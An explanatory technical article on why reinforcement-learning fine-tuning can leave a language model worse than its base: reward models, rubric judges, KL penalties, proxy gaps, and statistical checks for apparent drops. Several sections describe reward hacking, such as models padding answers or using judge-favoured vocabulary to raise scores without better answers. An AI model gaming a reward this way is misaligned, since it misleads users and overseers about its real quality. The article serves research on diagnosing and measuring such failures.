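# Why a fine-tuned language model can score worse than its base model

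## What is compared, and how a reward trains a model

Developers usually pre-train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it towards answers that people want. Much fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is only a proxy for quality, so training can raise it and still leave the model answering worse than before. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. When three strong language models judged the answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model to its starting point on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred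 the starting point on 78.4%.

### Worse than which model, and at what

"Base model" often means a raw pre-trained network, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues instead started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the model that outscored their trained one could already follow instructions. The most useful base for finding the cause of a loss is the model immediately before the training in question, whether raw or instruction-tuned. A comparison with the raw network mixes the effect of the reward with the effects of every training stage in between.

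Whether a fine-tuned model looks worse than its base model depends just as much on the measure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. But reinforcement learning also pushed scores below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation set.

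A model can seem to get better or worse on the same set of questions, depending on how its answers are graded. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the medical model of Mahmoud and colleagues rose from 0.212 to 0.308 over training. When judges rated its answers to HealthBench questions without the criteria, the overall mark fell from 4.64 to 4.41 out of 7. In a related medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 31.9, while accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 62.6. Checking a claim that a model got worse therefore requires knowing the starting model, the questions and the grader.

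### From comparisons to a reward model

The pipeline behind InstructGPT is still the clearest example. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word.

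Turning pairs into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out together with the rest of the mathematics. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

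where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model $r_\phi$ learns by minimising, on average over the pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A pair that the model orders correctly by two points costs about 0.13, and a pair that it orders wrongly by two points costs about 2.13, so most of the correction comes from misordered pairs.

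This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change it. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Ouyang and colleagues set the overall level by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

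### Judges and rubrics

Many newer pipelines do without a reward model and prompt an existing language model, the judge, to grade each response. Often the judge works through a rubric for the prompt, returning 1 for each criterion that the response meets and 0 otherwise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the plain form of the resulting reward:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ the verdict on it. With weights 5, 3 and 2, a response that misses only the middle criterion earns 0.7. Rubrics can also list faults, and in the version of Mahmoud and colleagues a response earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates two decisions inside such a reward, the choice of criteria and the rule that combines the verdicts, and either can be at fault.

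The proxy reward is the number that training optimises, whether it comes from a reward model or a judge. The gold score is an independent, more trusted measure that training does not use. Theoretical work tends to treat it as the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, models it as a reward that encodes human preferences and is never observed. In experiments, the gold score usually comes from a larger reward model, a panel of stronger judges or a group of people, and it has errors of its own.

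### Training against the reward

The model in training is called the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model, here the model that comes out of supervised fine-tuning. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

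The KL divergence measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the base model. It is zero when the two distributions match. If a policy drops responses that made up half of the base model's probability and doubles the probability of each of the others, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

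The training code samples responses, subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from the reward of each, and makes those with higher adjusted rewards more likely. InstructGPT used an algorithm called PPO for this. Recent work with rubrics mostly uses GRPO, which compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. The KL coefficient $\beta$ varies considerably between studies. Mahmoud and colleagues set it to 0.01, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained with no KL penalty by default.

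When $\beta$ is above zero, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the base model gives a plain answer nine times in ten, with reward 0, and a padded answer one time in ten, with reward 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the padded answer gains a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$ and the policy gives the padded answer more than 99.9% of the time. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the padded answer deserved its extra point. (Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this same formula to train the policy on the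 preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model.)

A useful fact follows from the objective alone. The base model is itself one of the candidates, and since its divergence from itself is zero, its value under the objective is simply its average reward. The optimum must do at least as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

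Divergence is never negative, so the exact optimum cannot have a lower proxy reward than the base model. The same is true when a fixed limit on divergence replaces the penalty, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, because the base model satisfies any such limit.

Suppose a run ends with a lower proxy reward than it started with, measured on the training prompts with the same reward, and the drop is larger than chance would explain. A bad reward cannot explain this drop on its own. Either the optimiser failed to find policies that were available to it, or the set-up differs from the objective above, perhaps because the penalty refers to some other model or the loss has additional terms. The final version of InstructGPT, for example, mixed in updates on pre-training text to repair drops in benchmark scores, and the inequality does not cover that combined objective.

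Best-of-n also applies a reward, but without training. It draws $n$ responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. On average this cannot lower the proxy reward either, and it moves the output distribution only a limited distance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the divergence, or about 1.8 for sixteen draws. Because no weights change, the training algorithm cannot have caused a poor gold score under best-of-n.

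### The proxy gap

So a sound optimiser raises the proxy reward, and whether the answers improve depends on what happens to the difference between the proxy and the gold score. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be a model's average proxy reward and $J(\pi)$ its average gold score on the same prompts. Wahi defines the signed proxy gap as $g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$. Write that down for the trained model and for the base model, subtract, and rearrange:

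$$\underbrace{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}_{\text{change in gold score}} \;=\; \underbrace{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_0)}_{\text{change in proxy reward}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)\big)}_{\text{change in proxy gap}}.$$

The trained model is worse than the base model exactly when the gap grows by more than the proxy reward does. Two invented runs, with both scores expressed as a fraction of rubric points, show how little the proxy reveals by itself:

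| | Proxy reward | Gold score | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Run A | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Run B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Both runs gained 0.20 on the proxy. In run A the gap widened by 0.10, so half of the gain was real. In run B it widened by 0.25, so the model's true score fell by 0.05. A widening gap is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove harm. Nor does the gap that the base model already had, because a judge that scores every response 0.05 too high still ranks them all correctly, and optimising its score does no damage.

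The identity is arithmetic and holds for any two numbers, but the gap is meaningful only when both scores share a scale. Subtracting a percentage of wins from a reward model's output gives a meaningless number. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* avoid this problem by grading the same responses against the same rubric with both the judge used in training and stronger judges from other model families. A reward model's scores have an arbitrary offset, but this does little harm because it shifts the gap of both models equally and cancels out of the change, provided both models answered the same prompts. A difference in units does not cancel, because doubling every proxy reward doubles the apparent gain and changes the gap too. Where no common unit exists, it is better to report the two changes side by side, which Wahi advises in any case.

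Two judges who apply the same rubric will both miss whatever it omits. In the medical run at the start of this section, the training judge's scores stayed close to the stronger panel's throughout, so the gap was small by that measure. The model still lost when the judges evaluated it without the rubric.

### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and overfitting

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

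$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some change in behavior raises one reward and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If its proxy reward covers only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, and the robot can safely follow it.

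The second proxy is safe only because the robot has so few choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can mix its options in any proportion, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is linear in how often each outcome occurs, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Language models do mix their options, so practically every proxy for answer quality is hackable in this sense. The definition is therefore a poor diagnostic, because it shows that a harmful change is possible but not whether a given training run will produce it.

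*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to the practical question. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour. This requirement excludes training on the true reward with its sign flipped, which is simply a wrong objective. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy scores lower on the true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, while policies trained on a smaller reward model, with no penalty for moving away from the base policy, had a median score of 9.16 across five seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices).

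Everyday use of "reward hacking" is somewhat broader than either definition, because it also covers exploits that leave quality unchanged. Wahi reports a prompt change that raised a judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new explanations used vocabulary that the judge scored highly. Precision at the actual task, finding defects, did not change. Most engineers would call that reward hacking, so it makes sense to use the term for any rise in the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended aim.

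Over-optimisation is a narrower term for the stretch of training in which the proxy reward is still rising but the gold score has begun to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured its extent by the gap between the two scores. An over-optimised model can still be better than its base. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weaker judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still well above its starting point. A model ends up below its base only if its score falls by more than it rose earlier in training, or never rises at all.

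Overfitting differs from over-optimisation, though their curves look similar. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones under the same measure. An over-optimised model has learned to earn the proxy reward even on new prompts. Computing the proxy reward on fresh prompts helps to tell them apart. If the proxy reward rises on the training prompts but falls on the fresh ones, the policy has overfitted. If it rises on both while the gold score falls, the problem is more likely to be the reward.

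The two faults can occur together, because a reward model is itself a trained network and can overfit. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled all the comparisons together, and they fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. Overfitting does not always make answers worse. Their supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out examples. Further passes still raised both the reward model's score and human ratings, and they trained for sixteen passes.

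## Checking that the drop is real

A lower score after fine-tuning may have nothing to do with the reward. The two models may have been given slightly different tests, the questions may happen to suit the base model, or the training run may have been unlucky. It makes sense to check for these in that order, because repeating an evaluation takes fairly little compute and a significance test on its results takes almost none, but finding out whether a run was unlucky means training the model again.

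### The same test for both models

An evaluation script puts each question into a prompt template and samples the model's answer at a set temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. The script cuts off the answer if it reaches a limit on tokens (words or pieces of words), and a parser extracts the final answer for marking. Changing any of these steps can change the score even when the model's weights stay the same.

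*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of them reported a much lower score for the base model than its official release or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its base model did in a fair test. The low base scores probably came from the answer formats, parsers, temperatures and token limits used, and from the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

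One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several rewards, including random ones, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A Graphcore Research review, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes that the paper reported 49.4% for the base model, compared with 64.3% elsewhere. The higher figure matches a measurement in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). Training on correct answers raised the score to 78.2%, which is a gain of 28.8 points over the paper's baseline but about 14 over the higher one. Rewarding answer format alone gave a gain of 16.4 points over the paper's baseline, but only 1.5 over the higher one.

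Another of the papers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example and reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on the same benchmark, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the critique. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the base model at 51.7%, which removes about two fifths of the gain. The summary also describes a paper that rewarded a model for its own confidence, where the base model outscored the trained one once the base model used the standard answer format.

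The critique is limited because Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not run the trained models themselves. A better script might have raised those models' scores too. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, maintains that the results hold across several prompts. It also illustrates the problem, reporting that meaningless placeholder text used as the prompt raised the untrained 7B model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Training on random rewards had added 21.4 points.

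All of these errors made training look better than it was, but they can also make it look worse, because training changes how long a model's answers are and how they end. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) describes a script that cut off a model's reasoning at 512 tokens, often before it reached an answer, and then used a loose parser to guess the answer. This made the model appear broken. With the reasoning mode off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a strict parser, the trained model scored 90.5% and its base model scored 89.5%.

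A missing answer line can also lower a score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. Their version of Qwen3.6 scored 83.3% on mathematics, down from 92.9% for the base model. However, it left out the final answer line that the parser reads on 18.2% of the questions, against 3.3% for the base. Among answers that included the line, the base scored 96.0% and the tuned model 95.8%. This comparison is not quite fair, since the questions without a final line may be the harder ones, but most of the drop clearly came from formatting. The drop still matters to anyone whose software reads that line, but missing lines are much easier to fix than a loss of mathematical ability.

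The first check is to count, for each model, how many answers hit the token limit and how many the parser could not read. If those rates differ between the models, it is worth reading a few dozen of the affected answers before doing any statistics.

Identical settings are the right default, but they can favor one model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone could move a model's accuracy by up to 15%, and they recommend choosing the best value for each model. They also found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their usual chat template, which a base model may not need. Verma, by contrast, insists on one script with the same prompts, decoding and parser for both. A reasonable compromise is to test both models in every setting that matters in use, because the result can depend heavily on the setting. One of Verma's models beat its base by 16.7 points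 when it always took the most likely next token, but lost by 23.6 points in a mode where it reasoned at length before answering.

Hardware and evaluation software can also change a score. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, scores on one small benchmark differed by up to 8%. Switching evaluation packages lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% but left another's unchanged. A base score copied from a leaderboard or an old report is therefore not a reliable comparison, and both models need to be evaluated with the same script on the same machines.

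### Sampling error

Suppose that both models have now taken the same test of 1,000 questions, and that the base scored 70.0% and the tuned model 67.5%. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error, which for a score $p$ on $N$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

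$$\sqrt{\frac{0.700 \times 0.300}{1000} + \frac{0.675 \times 0.325}{1000}} \approx 0.021.$$

The drop of 2.5 points is then about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 23% of the time.

But the models answered the same questions, and the question-level results contain more information than the two totals:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
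|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 610 | 90 |
| Base model wrong | 65 | 235 |

Training lost 90 questions and gained 65. Score each lost question as −1, each gained question as +1 and the rest as 0. The average is −0.025, the same drop as before, but its standard error is now

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.155 - 0.025^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0124,$$

where 0.155 is the share of questions that changed. That makes $z$ about 2.0, and chance would produce such a gap only about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 4.9 points, so there probably is a drop, but it could be trivial or quite serious.

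Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models and others easy for both. The unpaired calculation counts this variation as noise, although it raises or lowers both scores together. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the last term is large when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If their successes were unrelated, about 430 questions would have changed instead of 155, and the paired standard error would be back at 2.1 points. A model and its fine-tuned version are usually close relatives, so this is a comparison in which pairing should pay off.

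The method also works for scores from a judge or a rubric. The difference on each prompt is the tuned model's score minus the base model's, and the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{N}$. A head-to-head win rate is already paired, so it can be tested against 50%. On 200 prompts without ties, a tuned model that wins 43% of comparisons is about two standard errors below 50%.

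Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the remaining error into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question on different tries. For a model's mark $A(x,\epsilon)$ on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}.$$

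If each model answers every question $K$ times and the marks are averaged, the prediction noise is divided by $K$ and the data noise does not change. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so repeated answers are often an easy way to settle a doubtful result. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest difference a typical unpaired comparison can detect is 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

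Running the base model twice with different seeds shows the prediction noise. If the two runs disagree on 120 of the 1,000 questions, then about 120 of the 155 changes in the table would have happened without any training, so the 90 lost questions are not a reliable list of things that training broke.

When only the totals are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error on most benchmarks is close to the standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. In the example this gives 1.4 points, not far from the true 1.24.

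No method of analysis can make up for a very small benchmark. AIME'24 and AMC'23, two popular sets of competition problems, have 30 and 40 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Repeated runs give a more stable average on AIME'24, but its 30 questions are still a small sample of mathematics.

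The three Open-RS models, trained by reinforcement learning from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, were reported to gain 10% to 15%. When re-measured over ten repetitions on AIME'24, they averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for their base, and none of the differences was significant. Some gains do remain under careful measurement. On MATH-500, three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, compared with 64.3% for the base model.

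### Training variance

A paired test can show that one particular set of weights is worse than the base model, which is enough to decide whether to release those weights. It doesn't show that the reward, or anything else in the recipe, caused the drop, because the same recipe with a different training seed might have produced a better model. The seed determines arbitrary details such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters.

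Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing training data and recipes before they checked how much scores varied between runs. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train one configuration three times, changing only the seed. On a Greek test of 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Sampling error on a test of that size is only about 3.4 points either way.

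The base model scored 77.2 on this test. Someone who had trained only the second model would have reported a fall of 8.5 points and looked for a cause, but with either of the other seeds they would have reported a fall of about one point. The second model really was worse. Much of its loss came from logic questions and from leaving out the requested answer line, which it did 41% of the time. Retraining with another seed would have been enough to fix this.

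How many runs does it take to see past this? If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the difference to detect, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number of seeds for each of two recipes as

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2, \qquad z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96,\quad z_\beta \approx 1.28.$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, so with a $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point effect needs about 11 seeds per recipe and a 3.2-point effect about 40.

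Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Its reported 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits, the formula gives anything from 3 to about 400 seeds for the 6.3-point effect. We can safely conclude from the experiment that single runs were unreliable in this set-up, but the exact seed counts are much less certain.

The formula is for comparing two training recipes. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base takes fewer runs, because the base is a fixed set of weights and adds no training variance. If the base's score is well measured, the factor of 2 drops out of the formula, and detecting the 3.2-point effect takes about 20 runs instead of 40.

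Not every set-up is so noisy. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write programs by reinforcement learning, with three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. The standard deviation between seeds was about half a point or less for a model with 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. Verma, working with smaller budgets, found about 5 points. The table applies the formula for a fixed base to the 2.5-point drop from the worked example:

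| Set-up | Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed to detect a 2.5-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B model | 0.5 | 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B model | 1.0 | 2 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 | 33 |
| Verma | 5.0 | 42 |

The small numbers are valid only if $\sigma$ is already known, and it can't be estimated from one run. A project also can't safely use another project's estimate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured how unevenly speech models perform across groups of speakers, and found that the number of seeds required changed by more than a factor of two when only the amount of training data changed. The variation between runs can differ just as much from one measure to another, even for the same models. The three Greek models varied widely in accuracy, but they all reasoned in Greek and at similar length.

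Scores can still vary between runs when the seed is fixed. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent that operates websites, and varied the seed and the sample of training data separately. The seed explained at most 10% of the variation in success. The rest came from the data sample and from differences between runs that were supposed to be identical. They estimate that, in a set-up as noisy as theirs, a single-run improvement of the size usually reported in the field would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. If the claim is about the recipe in general, a useful repeat therefore also draws a new sample of training data.

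Averages can mislead here too. On a task that required clicking a particular search filter, five of Sahu and Pandey's runs succeeded 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time. The mean is 53%, but no run came within 20 points of it. The Greek seeds, with two good runs and one poor one, may follow the same pattern, although three runs are too few to tell. If a recipe usually works but occasionally fails badly, it is better to list every run than to report a mean and a standard deviation, because readers need to know how often it fails and what the failed runs have in common.

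### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers save the model at intervals during training, and they often evaluate each of these checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. That score tends to be too high, because picking the highest favors checkpoints that got lucky on the test. Suppose that ten checkpoints each have a true score of 50% and the test has 36 questions, which gives a standard error of 8.3 points. If the measured scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, or about 63%. With 500 questions, the bias shrinks to about 3.4 points. Real checkpoints answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

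Verma chose a checkpoint of a search agent that had scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each. On 500-question versions of those sets, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. If the base model had scored 60% on the larger version of the first set, the trained model would have seemed to go from better than the base model to worse.

Choosing a checkpoint for its score on a set of questions biases that score upward, so the reported score should come from a different set. The base model isn't chosen this way, so comparing the two on the selection set favours the trained model. Choosing prompts, temperatures or seeds for their results creates the same bias. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a pattern that fits this explanation, though they describe it more broadly as overfitting to the benchmark. A model called LIMR scored 30.7% on AIME'24, ten points above its base model,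 but on AIME'25 it scored 7.8% and the base model scored 8.7%.

An apparent drop may also be a chance result picked out from many benchmarks. A developer who compares two equally good models on 20 benchmarks should expect about one difference to pass the usual 5% test by chance, and may be tempted to investigate only that one. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that L1-Exact, a model trained partly to keep its answers short, scored 4.3 points below its base model on AIME'24, a gap of little more than one question out of 30. On the five other benchmarks, it scored between one point below the base model and 1.7 points above. The quickest way to check a suspicious result is to test both models on new, similar questions chosen before anyone sees the scores.

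### What noise looks like

If training has no real effect on quality and results scatter evenly around the base score, each run is as likely to score above the base as below it. Three runs would all score below it one time in eight, and five runs one time in 32. If the difference changes sign from seed to seed, there is no reason to look for a cause in the reward until more runs show a consistent direction.

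Within a single training run, noise makes the score fluctuate between checkpoints, while a real effect tends to grow. Zheng and colleagues give an unusually clear example. Some of their rewards tested programs only on small inputs, which let slow programs pass, while others also tested them on large inputs. After 400 training steps, the models all failed in much the same ways. By step 3,600 their failures had diverged in order of how strict their rewards were, and by step 6,400 the gaps had widened. On the hard problems, the 32B models trained with a lenient reward exceeded time or memory limits on 17.3% of attempts, compared with 8.7% for those trained on all the tests. The standard deviation between seeds was about one point. Yet the overall solve rates at that stage were not meaningfully different, at 61.7% and 61.6%.

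Even a smooth training curve doesn't prove that the drop is real. Wang notes that the curve plots every checkpoint's score on the same questions, so it shows prediction noise but not data noise. Two models' curves can stay apart for thousands of steps because the questions happen to suit one of the models, and only testing on new questions will reveal this.

A faulty test affects every run alike, so agreement between runs can't reveal the fault. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all twelve fine-tuned models they examined did worse than the base on commonsense questions, by about 3.0 points, which looked like typical forgetting. When they put the same questions in a format that restricted how the models could answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

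## Reading the reward curve against an independent score

If a fine-tuned model still scores worse than its base model after a fair test and repeated runs, the reward is the first thing to examine. The usual method is to score the checkpoints saved during training with both the proxy reward and an independent gold score, then look for the point where the two curves diverge. Comparing only the base and finished models wouldn't show what happened in between.

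### Scoring the checkpoints

The procedure needs a few hundred prompts that training did not use. The base model, plotted as step 0, and every later checkpoint answer all of them with the same settings. The proxy and the gold judge then grade the same answers, which gives one point on each curve per checkpoint. Step 0 is needed to tell whether a model is worse than its base, and not just worse than it was at its best.

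The horizontal axis can be training steps or KL divergence from the base model. Steps are simpler, but KL is better for comparing runs with different learning rates, since a faster run moves further from the base model in the same number of steps. Averaging the log of the ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the base model's, over responses sampled from the checkpoint, gives an estimate of the KL. Training software often logs this as an average per token, and multiplying by the response length gives the total per response. For example, a logged value of 0.01 on 400-token answers means a divergence of about 4.

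| Proxy reward | Gold score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is still improving the answers |
| Rises | Levels off | The extra reward comes from something that the gold score doesn't measure |
| Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation, unless the gold judge's errors are changing |
| Falls | Falls | A problem with the optimiser or the set-up, or overfitting to the training prompts |

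The third row is the important one, and *Rubric Dropout* gives the main argument for trusting it. If the gold judge scores every answer five points too low, its whole curve shifts down by five points, but the change from one checkpoint to the next stays the same. Likewise, a proxy judge that scores every answer too high by a fixed amount raises its whole curve. A fixed bias in either judge can therefore create a large gap between the curves, but it can't make one rise while the other falls.

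The argument fails if the bias changes with the policy. If the gold judge gives long answers lower scores and the policy's answers get longer during training, the gold curve will fall even if readers like the longer answers. It is worth reading some answers from late in training, and grading a sample with another judge or with people, before blaming the reward.

When two scores use different scales, their curves can be compared only by direction. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge that reasons before it grades. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the reference ("gold") judge fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings come from separate contests, so the gap of about 1,000 points between them at step 320 means nothing. But on the usual Elo scale, known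 from chess, the 301-point fall in the gold rating means that the gold judge would prefer the later checkpoint to the earlier one only about 15% of the time. The paper describes this as a divergence from the reference judge, not a decline in quality as people would see it.

A model can also get worse while its reward stays steady. Verma trained a search agent whose reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent received separate rewards for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting, so it could keep its total up while losing accuracy.

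### Human judgments of over-optimised summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew an early version of this plot for language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with people supplying the gold score. Their models summarized Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. InstructGPT later used essentially the same training pipeline.

The researchers varied the amount of optimisation by changing the KL coefficient $\beta$. With one version of the reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies with KLs of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, respectively. The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries they published had a KL of 250. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

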